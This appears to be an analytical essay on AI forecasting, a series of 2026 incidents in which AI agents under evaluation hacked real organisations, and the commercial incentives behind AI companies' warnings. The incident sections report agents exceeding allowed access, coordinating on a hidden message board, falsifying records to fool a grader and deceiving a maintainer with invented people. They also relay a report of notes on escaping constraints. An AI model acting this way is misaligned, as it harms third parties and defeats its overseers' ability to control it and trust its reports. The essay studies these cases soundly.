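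Kokotajlo had also published a forecast in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, covering the years to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it got many things wrong but correctly predicted American restrictions on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step before they answer. In the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. The essay's predictions have done moderately well so far. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of the main ones as on track, two as undecided, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would overturn each verdict, so readers can check the ratings.

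*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, but more cautious forecasters have erred in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) finds that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Neither error is small, so citing only one gives a one-sided account of the forecasting record.

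Sceptics seldom write down their expectations in a form that others can check. Narayanan and Kapoor are an exception. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give no probabilities, but they try to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies, which people adopted gradually and kept under control. They would be wrong if organisations handed over control of important work much faster than they expect, but evidence that AI can do a task would not refute them.

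All the graded predictions concern capabilities, money and the speed of research. None tests whether advanced systems will have goals of their own or whether people could correct them, so even a perfect score for the first half of *AI 2027* would lend little support to its ending. The disagreement about extinction is mostly about that second half. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and people who were not, and looked for events that would change their minds. Near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities mattered little to either group. The worried group's views depended most on whether research on controlling AI succeeds, while the sceptics' depended more on whether lethal technologies develop and whether anyone demonstrates an AI system seeking power in a harmful way.

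## What the incidents of 2026 show and how they are read

El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed an AI system with autonomous strategic awareness, and the record at the time supported him. People who warned about uncontrolled AI had arguments and laboratory results, but critics could fairly ask them for a real case. Several occurred in the summer of 2026, and the debate shifted to what they mean.

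All of the incidents involved AI agents. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport explains how an agent works. An ordinary program, called the harness, sends a language model a description of a task and prompts it for the next step. The harness tries to carry out that step, sends the model the result, and prompts it again. This loop can run for days with nobody watching.

### The attack on Hugging Face

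On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had gone to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent some faulty software and asks it to use a particular flaw to reach hidden text. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another.

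The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

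Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about an automated grader. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the prescribed way. The agents soon found a shortcut that produced the right answer to any task, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the grader would check how they had got it, and they spent days looking for ways to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using such a grader, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting their answers.

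Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. Some falsified the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain such falsifications, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could see. The agents' reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would have meant manipulating a real person. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

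OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions for the investigation, and it could remove confidential details, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted anything important that it removed. A bigger weakness is that there was far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of motive.

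OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that agents used a secret message board throughout May and June, that staff did not notice for weeks, and that the agents broke out again two days after a clean-up. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI wiped the message board in early July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, and let the tests resume. The agents had a new board within about a day.

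### Anthropic's review and the British tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, starting in April, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test environments. The models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. Presumably most of the test environments were properly closed, so six in 141,006 understates how often Claude misbehaves when it has the chance.

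Each incident involved a different model. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company but kept attacking it. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic sees a hint that newer models behave better, but says that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish this.

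On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) detected an incident in its own tests. It had been running seven models on simulated networks, 122 runs in all, and had deliberately left internet access open and the developers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five).

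Most of the 19 belong to one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. The agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI cannot say to what extent the agent believed the people it was deceiving were real.

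Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that OpenAI disclosed another hacking case on the day AISI published. In *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, Fabio Goncalves De Oliviera lists a Meta model among those said to have "gone rogue". He distrusts that description.

### A prediction come true, or badly run tests

People who had warned about AI agents saw the summer's incidents as confirmation that a system trained to succeed at tasks will pursue them in ways that nobody authorised. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the Hugging Face attack "an early example of an AI system that has 'gone rogue'", because no human knew of it or approved it. OpenAI describes its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed his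 call for an international ban on superintelligence.

Others attribute the same events to careless engineering. The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". She accuses OpenAI of describing its negligence "in the register of awe", so that its apology also served as advertising for the product. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says OpenAI finds it convenient to credit its models with autonomy or intent they don't have, because this relieves the company of responsibility.

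People who blame the tests disagree on policy. Klonick wants mandatory incident reports, outside audits and liability for harm to third parties, and thinks talk of machines that are too powerful leads Congress to the wrong remedies, such as a kill switch. The Contrarian, which also favours regulation, calls superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink". The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, writes that "software does not have an independent desire for freedom" and concludes that engineers should fix the problem without new approval regimes.

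How well the charge of careless engineering fits depends on the test. The comparison below draws on Wijk and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Closed, but agents got through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions | Use one specified flaw only | Find the hidden text; there is no internet | Solve the challenge; no rule against deceiving people |
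| Difficulty | Many tasks impossible | Target out of reach in some runs | Hard, and a faulty prompt sometimes made it look impossible |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face | Anthropic, months later for the earliest case | AISI, within days |

Klonick's conclusion that "someone left the door open" describes Anthropic's case well. Anthropic itself calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". OpenAI's agents, however, had to get past at least some barrier, and did so through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. Klonick wrote four weeks before the investigators published, and the later details support both sides. The agents worked for days to get round an explicit rule, but the company had seen agents misuse the same software weeks earlier.

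*Models Don't Go Rogue*, by Eryk Salvaggio in Cybernetic Forests, offers the best evidence that the set-up drove the behaviour. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. But in some of AISI's runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so an impossible task is not necessary for the behaviour to occur.

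Salvaggio also writes that OpenAI turned off all of the model's safety mechanisms, but this is an overstatement. Wijk and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol was not a "helpful-only" model, meaning a version without the usual safety training, and their understanding was that the research model wasn't either. Anthropic's three models weren't helpful-only either. The developers of Sol and of Anthropic's models had removed filters and monitoring that run outside the model. Anthropic says these would have blocked what its models did. That is reassuring about the products on sale, but it also means that safety training alone was not enough to prevent this behavior.

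Hardly anyone disputes that the break-ins happened, that no person ordered them, that the testers took too few precautions, or that the agents were trying to pass a test and had no plan to escape. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) makes the last point about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. People disagree about whether the behaviour comes from the models, and so will recur in other settings, or from the way people tested them. A few people do reject the facts. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about AI, writes in *Going rogue* that he heard from an academic computer scientist who defended the idea that OpenAI had staged the affair as publicity. That idea is hard to reconcile with the fact that a victim went to the authorities before OpenAI said anything, or that a government institute reported similar conduct in its own tests.

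### "Rogue", "escape" and 1,200 agents

The disputed vocabulary is widespread, even in sober sources. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) mentions OpenAI's "rogue models" as if the term were a plain description. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Raghavan write that OpenAI's "science experiment had escaped the lab". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further and spoke of three successive "AI civilisations". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Free University of Brussels (VUB), criticises that story and says OpenAI encouraged the human-like framing.

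Salvaggio objects even to the phrase "1,200 agents", because it suggests 1,200 separate minds. He is right. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so the 700 participants should not be counted as 700 independent decisions to attack. The copying is also a reason for concern, because copies share their faults and a thousand of them can make the same mistake at once. Their cooperation may simply have carried over from training. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations.

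One can describe the whole incident without attributing wishes or feelings to the model. The harness kept prompting the model for a next step, and the model kept generating steps that led into another company's network. The damage to Hugging Face is the same however one describes the incident, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't require the model to desire anything.

The choice of words still matters because each implies a prediction. "Escape" suggests that the system was trying to get out and will try again, but OpenAI's agents were searching for information about a grader, and getting out would not in itself have helped them find it. "Misconfiguration" suggests that a better set-up will end the problem, and nobody has shown that either. Khlaaf's complaint is strongest on blame, because headlines about rogue AI draw attention away from the company that switched off the filters and restarted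 the tests.

### What the incidents add to the argument for catastrophe

After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern" but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. The disclosures support some steps of the larger argument more than others.

AI systems have now been observed taking unauthorised actions. In a looser sense, they have also been observed pursuing something other than what their developers wanted, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill and its agents pursued a passing grade. Anthropic says it saw no sign of a model with a goal of its own, and nothing in the other cases clearly contradicts that. The systems took their goals from the tasks they were given, but went too far in pursuing them.

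Some evidence supports Carlsmith's claim that systems will seek power because it helps with almost any plan. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 66 as interested in credentials or shared infrastructure in general, beyond their immediate needs. The researchers had no time to check those classifications in detail. The power involved was also small, just a few days' access to some computers for the sake of a test score.

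Coordination is the most striking addition. Carlsmith had suggested that copies of a system might coordinate better than any human organisation, which was conjecture before July. The agents divided up work, handed over notes as their time ran out, and agreed on a way to sign messages after one had accidentally impersonated another. They were also clumsy. One announced a risky step, allowed about forty seconds for objections and went ahead. There is now evidence that agents will organise without orders, but not that they do it better than people.

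Both cases also involved deception, but of different targets. OpenAI's agents falsified records to fool an automated grader and rarely reasoned about hiding from people. In AISI's worst case, the agent lied directly to people, so its deception is more worrying, even though the case was far smaller in scale.

The incidents did not test whether people would permanently lose control. The models' weights never left OpenAI's computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, so OpenAI could still stop them. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped all at once early on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and some of those noted the loss of access and waited. But the message board returned soon after OpenAI had wiped it, which is a small example of a failed correction.

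Reuters, quoted in Platformer, cited unnamed sources who said that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how to get free of the company's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The report is unconfirmed. It would matter more if confirmed, because it would describe interference with oversight itself.

The incidents of 2026 provide no evidence about whether AI can improve itself in an accelerating loop or whether a machine could outplan humanity. They bear on only the fourth of Carlsmith's six premises, and only on its claim about power-seeking, not its claim about a trillion dollars of damage. His disagreement with the superforecasters about whether humanity would permanently lose power is unchanged, and extinction remains as conjectural as it was in June.

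### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The most useful experiment would repeat the same tasks in a properly closed environment, with solvable problems, live monitoring and a clear statement of what is off limits. Researchers would count all attempts to break those limits, including failed ones. If the attempts all but disappeared, the people who blame the tests would be largely right. If agents kept trying, the fault would lie in the models, and good containment would only hide it.

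Anthropic expects that a prompt specifying which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. OpenAI's experience is evidence against this, because its agents had a clear rule and tried hard to get round it. But that rule concerned how to solve the task, and it may be easier to train a model to leave strangers alone than to stop it cheating at a test it cannot pass. A model may also behave well because it has recognised a test. Mythos 5, by contrast, mistook the real internet for a simulation, which shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks its surroundings are real.

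Evidence from ordinary use would also help. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, which supports attributing the activity to the tests, but how strongly depends on how thoroughly people have looked. Anthropic did not find its April break-ins until July, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search.

The cause may lie in training. METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the underlying problem, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues covered none of these questions. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens said it was "hard to say" how plausible the two companies' explanations were. The companies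 hold the transcripts and training records that would make this easier to judge.

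## How the promise and the danger serve the companies that build AI

The companies that hold those records also depend financially on the story that the records could support or undermine. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money by promising machines that match or surpass people, and both say that such machines could do terrible harm. Many critics regard the warning as part of the sales pitch. That accusation was hard to test while the companies could issue warnings without giving anything up. In 2026 both companies held back models, and Anthropic asked for laws that would bind it, so the accusation can now be checked against some of their conduct.

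### Promises with no due date

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* how a vague and distant goal attracts money. Ordinary hype raises expectations for a product that people can soon try, and if the product disappoints, investors withdraw their money. "Deep hype" is built on a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified time, so nobody can check the promise now. He contrasts AGI with insulin, which has a purpose everyone knows, so a company whose version fails has little room to recover. Because AGI is supposed to do almost anything, its makers can replace a disappointing use with another.

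He sorts the unknowns about AGI into nine kinds. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it is for, when it will come and how it will earn money. The other five are its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each unknown leaves room for a hopeful or frightening story. He calls these stories "sociotechnical fictions" because they carry the authority of science, so people don't recognise them as fiction.

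Venture capitalists then make money from these stories. In Belsunces Gonçalves's account, they speculate on future markets, unprofitable companies and technology that does not exist yet. They also speculate in ethical terms, by backing projects that claim to safeguard humanity. Talk of danger helps them present these risky investments as a duty as much as talk of abundance does.

Distant and vague promises need not put investors off, because the larger the payoff they imagine, the smaller the chance of it they need to believe in. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they believe a company has a 1% chance of being worth $30 trillion one day. On paper that chance is worth $300 billion, which is how investors valued OpenAI in April 2025. If the chance is really 0.1%, it is worth only $30 billion. Nobody can show which figure is right, for the same reason that nobody can check small probabilities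 of extinction.

The predicted date of AGI has to be close enough to justify spending now. Belsunces Gonçalves lists predictions by people who run AI companies. In 2011 Shane Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and a month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AGI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifts in the predicted dates often reflect funding cycles, but he doesn't test this by comparing when forecasts were made with when funding rounds took place. Some of these promises are also easier to check than his theory allows, since Legg's date is now two years away.

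His paper is a work of theory based on public statements. It doesn't measure how much investors were moved by talk of AGI and how much by sales. He also wrongly places the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause after a Senate hearing in May of that year.

The claim that AGI companies lack a clear way to make money has dated fastest. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025. It reached $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the blogger thezvi of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Sales to customers clearly account for part of the investment. But the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic reportedly sought was more than fifty times that revenue, so most of it depended on what investors expected of the company's future.

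### From promise to authority

The same stories give the people who tell them influence over matters far from software. Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) studies how this works in two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds the same four moves in both, though Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten thousand.

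Altman and Amodei both begin by distancing themselves from hype. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then projects a doubling of the human lifespan and cures for most mental illness. Both present AGI as the next stage of history. Altman, for example, sums up decades of disputed research choices as "deep learning worked". Both acknowledge risks without tempering their forecasts. Neither mentions competitors, revenue or investors, which obscures their commercial interests and makes their companies look like humanity's guides to the future.

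Barkett argues that the pattern comes from the companies' position, because competitors with different cultures would otherwise want to sound different. This argument is less convincing than the close reading. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, so the two companies share much of their history and vocabulary. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain part of the resemblance. A comparison with other AI companies, or with nuclear fusion firms, might show whether the four moves are specific to AGI. Barkett makes clear that the study does not examine whether readers believed either essay.

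Amodei's later writing fits the pattern only in part. In an essay of January 2026 he repeated the first move, criticising "doomerism" for language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and then warning that real danger was considerably closer than in 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. But in September he wrote openly about commercial incentives, and in November he argued that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build AI. He also said outright that Anthropic was founded to make AI less risky than it would be without the company, which readers can dispute much more easily than if he had only implied it.

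The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, argues that once officials accept such a vision of AGI, it becomes "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about the harm data centres do to the climate. He reasoned that people aren't organised to solve climate change, so the best chance is to build AGI and let it find the answer. By this reasoning, any present harm looks small compared with what AGI will fix later, and its advocates don't have to explain how it will do so, as earlier enthusiasts for technical fixes did.

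AI Now argues that warnings of extinction, like promises about AI, make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the idea that the United States must develop advanced AI before China does. It also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on military AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and achieved little. That case shows that a grand promise about AI can attract public money and fail, but not that the present promise will fail too. AI Now relies on examples and quotations and does not measure how much the promises or the warnings have changed policy or investment.

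### How the story sets the companies' priorities

The histories of OpenAI and Anthropic support AI Now's claim that fear has helped to build the industry, since both companies exist partly because people feared what others would build. OpenAI wrote in its 2015 founding statement that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were concerned about safety.

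In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the reasoning behind Anthropic. He argues that others will build powerful AI anyway, so a careful company can do good by showing that safe practices are possible and making its competitors copy them. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those firms then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Whether the good influence outweighs the acceleration is a conjecture, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without Anthropic.

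Forecasts of danger also shape the companies' safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards when its models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk. To write such a threshold, someone has to imagine a harm, work out which ability would make it possible, and design a test for that ability. These thresholds let a company act before the first disaster, but they offer no protection against a danger that nobody imagined. The tests may also miss dangerous abilities. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic, in its draft prospectus, calls models' awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

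A threshold also needs a consequence for crossing it. Until February 2026 Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new rule follows from the founding story, because stopping alone makes the world no safer if someone less careful would take the lead. But companies could use that reasoning to excuse almost any speed, and it applies most strongly when competition is fiercest, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners.

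The story encourages both safety research and work on self-improving AI. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. In November the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and said more than a hundred would follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Yet on thezvi's reading of the share filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

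Amodei, meanwhile, calls full recursive self-improvement dangerous for any AI company. He distinguishes between AI that helps people build the next model and AI that builds it with no people involved, so the two positions don't flatly contradict each other. But the difference is one of degree, and for now each company decides for itself how much AI help is too much.

### Why warn about your own product?

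Few companies have told the public that their product might contribute to human extinction. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on Amodei's September essay, Alberto reports that interpretations of the essay ranged from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a plan far too weak for the danger. Four common explanations for such warnings lead to different expectations.

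| Explanation | What the company should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Give up money or speed even when its rivals don't |
| Marketing | Describe dangers that make the product look powerful, and change little that costs anything |
| Regulatory capture | Ask for rules that it already meets and newcomers can't afford, and for protection from stricter ones |
| Delay that favours incumbents | Ask for everyone to slow down together, so that the order of the race stays the same |

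These explanations can all be true at once. A person may believe a warning, profit from it and support rules that happen to suit his company.

#### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and Hugging Face had been attacked. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first of these steps.

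The attack is an observed fact, but Amodei's further prediction is conjecture: within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Unlike the promises that Belsunces Gonçalves describes, this prediction has a date, but a claim about what a swarm "could be capable of" will be hard to refute even in September 2027. The description of progress as "drastically faster" is also stronger than Anthropic's own report that month, which found no sustained doubling of its pace.

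A believer would have written this essay, but a company preparing to sell shares might have written it too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Amodei gives some support to the explanation based on delay, because he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competitors who agree to hold back their products normally risk breaking competition law, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support.

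Critics have said that Anthropic wants a slowdown because it is ahead, but in November they said it wanted one because it was falling behind. Google had released four new models in about a month, and one commentator joked that Amodei wanted the government to stop recursive self-improvement just as Google might be achieving it. Either motive is possible, but since critics infer self-interest whether Anthropic is ahead or behind, its position in the race is little evidence for either motive.

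Altman and Musk endorsed the September essay within days, which required no sacrifice from them. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

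#### The share prospectus

In its public filing in October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the listed dangers include models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail.

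This is weaker evidence of motive than the headlines suggested. US law requires companies to disclose risks before they sell shares, and investors can't easily sue a company for hiding a danger it described at length. Anthropic devoted about twice as large a share of its filing to risks as SpaceX did. The legal duty doesn't explain that difference, but a cautious lawyer would be enough to explain it.

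If fear were the main selling point, Anthropic would probably also make more of it to investors. Thezvi found that its IPO filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most safety problems as ordinary engineering, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the danger is severe, so he may be quick to see understatement. Anthropic still makes the fourth of Barkett's moves in the filing by presenting itself as best placed to deal with the risk, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes. The company also admits, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*, that competition pushes it to keep releasing more capable models.

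#### Delays that cost money

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents, according to the Associated Press. Days later it decided to hold back a new model because it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Reuters identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Altman also signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own share sale while safety risks were mounting.

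Marketing is a poor explanation for OpenAI's pauses, because a company can't sell a model that it has shelved. Belief in catastrophe would explain them, but so would ordinary prudence. An agent that breaks into other people's computers exposes its maker to lawsuits and frightens off customers, so even a company with no opinion about superintelligence would have good reason to keep it off the market. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI took the misbehaviour seriously, but not that it expects anything worse.

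Anthropic's conduct in November is better evidence of sincerity. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and his competitors were not obliged to wait too.

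There are reasons to discount this. Outsiders have little way of knowing whether the training would have started in November. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, but he wants the law to require 60 to 90. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news. Investors may have expected the delay to cost the company little, found the caution reassuring, or reacted to something else.

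Amodei kept issuing warnings after the shares began trading, and he asked for stricter rules. This weakens one version of the marketing explanation, that the warnings were only a way to sell the share offering.

A broader version of the argument still holds. In late 2025 Amodei said that businesses want models they can easily understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, caution is good for sales as well as for safety. The Race to the Top is supposed to align the two, and where it succeeds, nobody can tell from a company's behaviour whether it cares about safety or sales.

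#### What Anthropic asks of lawmakers

Critics who warn of regulatory capture argue that regulation will end up serving the firms it is meant to govern. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and then shut everyone else out, because only they can afford enough lawyers. The law would apply only to frontier companies, so a start-up would be exempt at first, but it would face the costs just as it became good enough to threaten the leaders.

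The demand for evaluators inside every company also fits this explanation, because Anthropic had already agreed to admit them. Six researchers from METR have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies have not given evaluators everything the promise implied, partly to protect their intellectual property.

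Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as an attempt to shelter the company. A company that wanted shelter would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield compliant firms from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. He would also let regulators block training runs, releases and even a company's internal use of its own models. These rules would hurt Anthropic as much as its competitors.

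However, a company risks little by requesting legislation that nobody expects to pass. President Trump had already rejected a slowdown, and he could veto any bill. Others have also proposed stricter measures than Amodei. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Companies could also capture their regulators whatever Amodei intends, because officials would need help to write the tests, and the people who know most about these systems work for the companies. Le Pogam complains, with some justice, that Amodei spends pages on how to align AI and none on how to align the officials who could stop it.

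### Useful, sincere and true

People usually give extra weight to a statement that harms the speaker. If a tobacco company had announced in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer, smokers would have had good reason to believe it. Showing that warnings about AI help AI companies therefore removes a reason to trust those warnings. It doesn't weaken the other evidence, including the break-ins that Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute reported independently of the developers.

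Critics often go further and treat the benefit to companies as a reason to think the stories are false. AI Now asks who benefits from talk of AGI and soon calls the promise and the danger "twin myths". It does cite surveys in which most researchers doubt that current methods will produce AGI. Those doubts are some evidence against the stories, but the benefit to companies is not. Belsunces Gonçalves first describes the feasibility of AGI as controversial, then says that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". He explains why companies would tell the story whether or not it is true, but nothing between the two statements settles the controversy.

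It is also hard to think of anything a chief executive could say that would contradict his theory, because he treats both calls for regulation and calls to abolish it as ways for technology leaders to keep control. Quartz makes the narrower claim that Amodei's January essay is partly a "positioning statement", but the essay could be that and still be correct about the risks.

Defenders make the opposite mistake when they treat sincerity as evidence. Saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the suggestion that Amodei is protecting his market position and believes he feels a genuine duty to describe what is coming. She may be right about him, but sincere people have predicted the end of the world many times, and his sincerity is no evidence that a swarm of agents will soon be able to seize the internet. Amodei makes a similar leap when he writes that Anthropic's record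 "validates the overall strategy". The record may show that a company can be fairly careful and still grow fast, but it can't show that the world is safer than it would have been without Anthropic.

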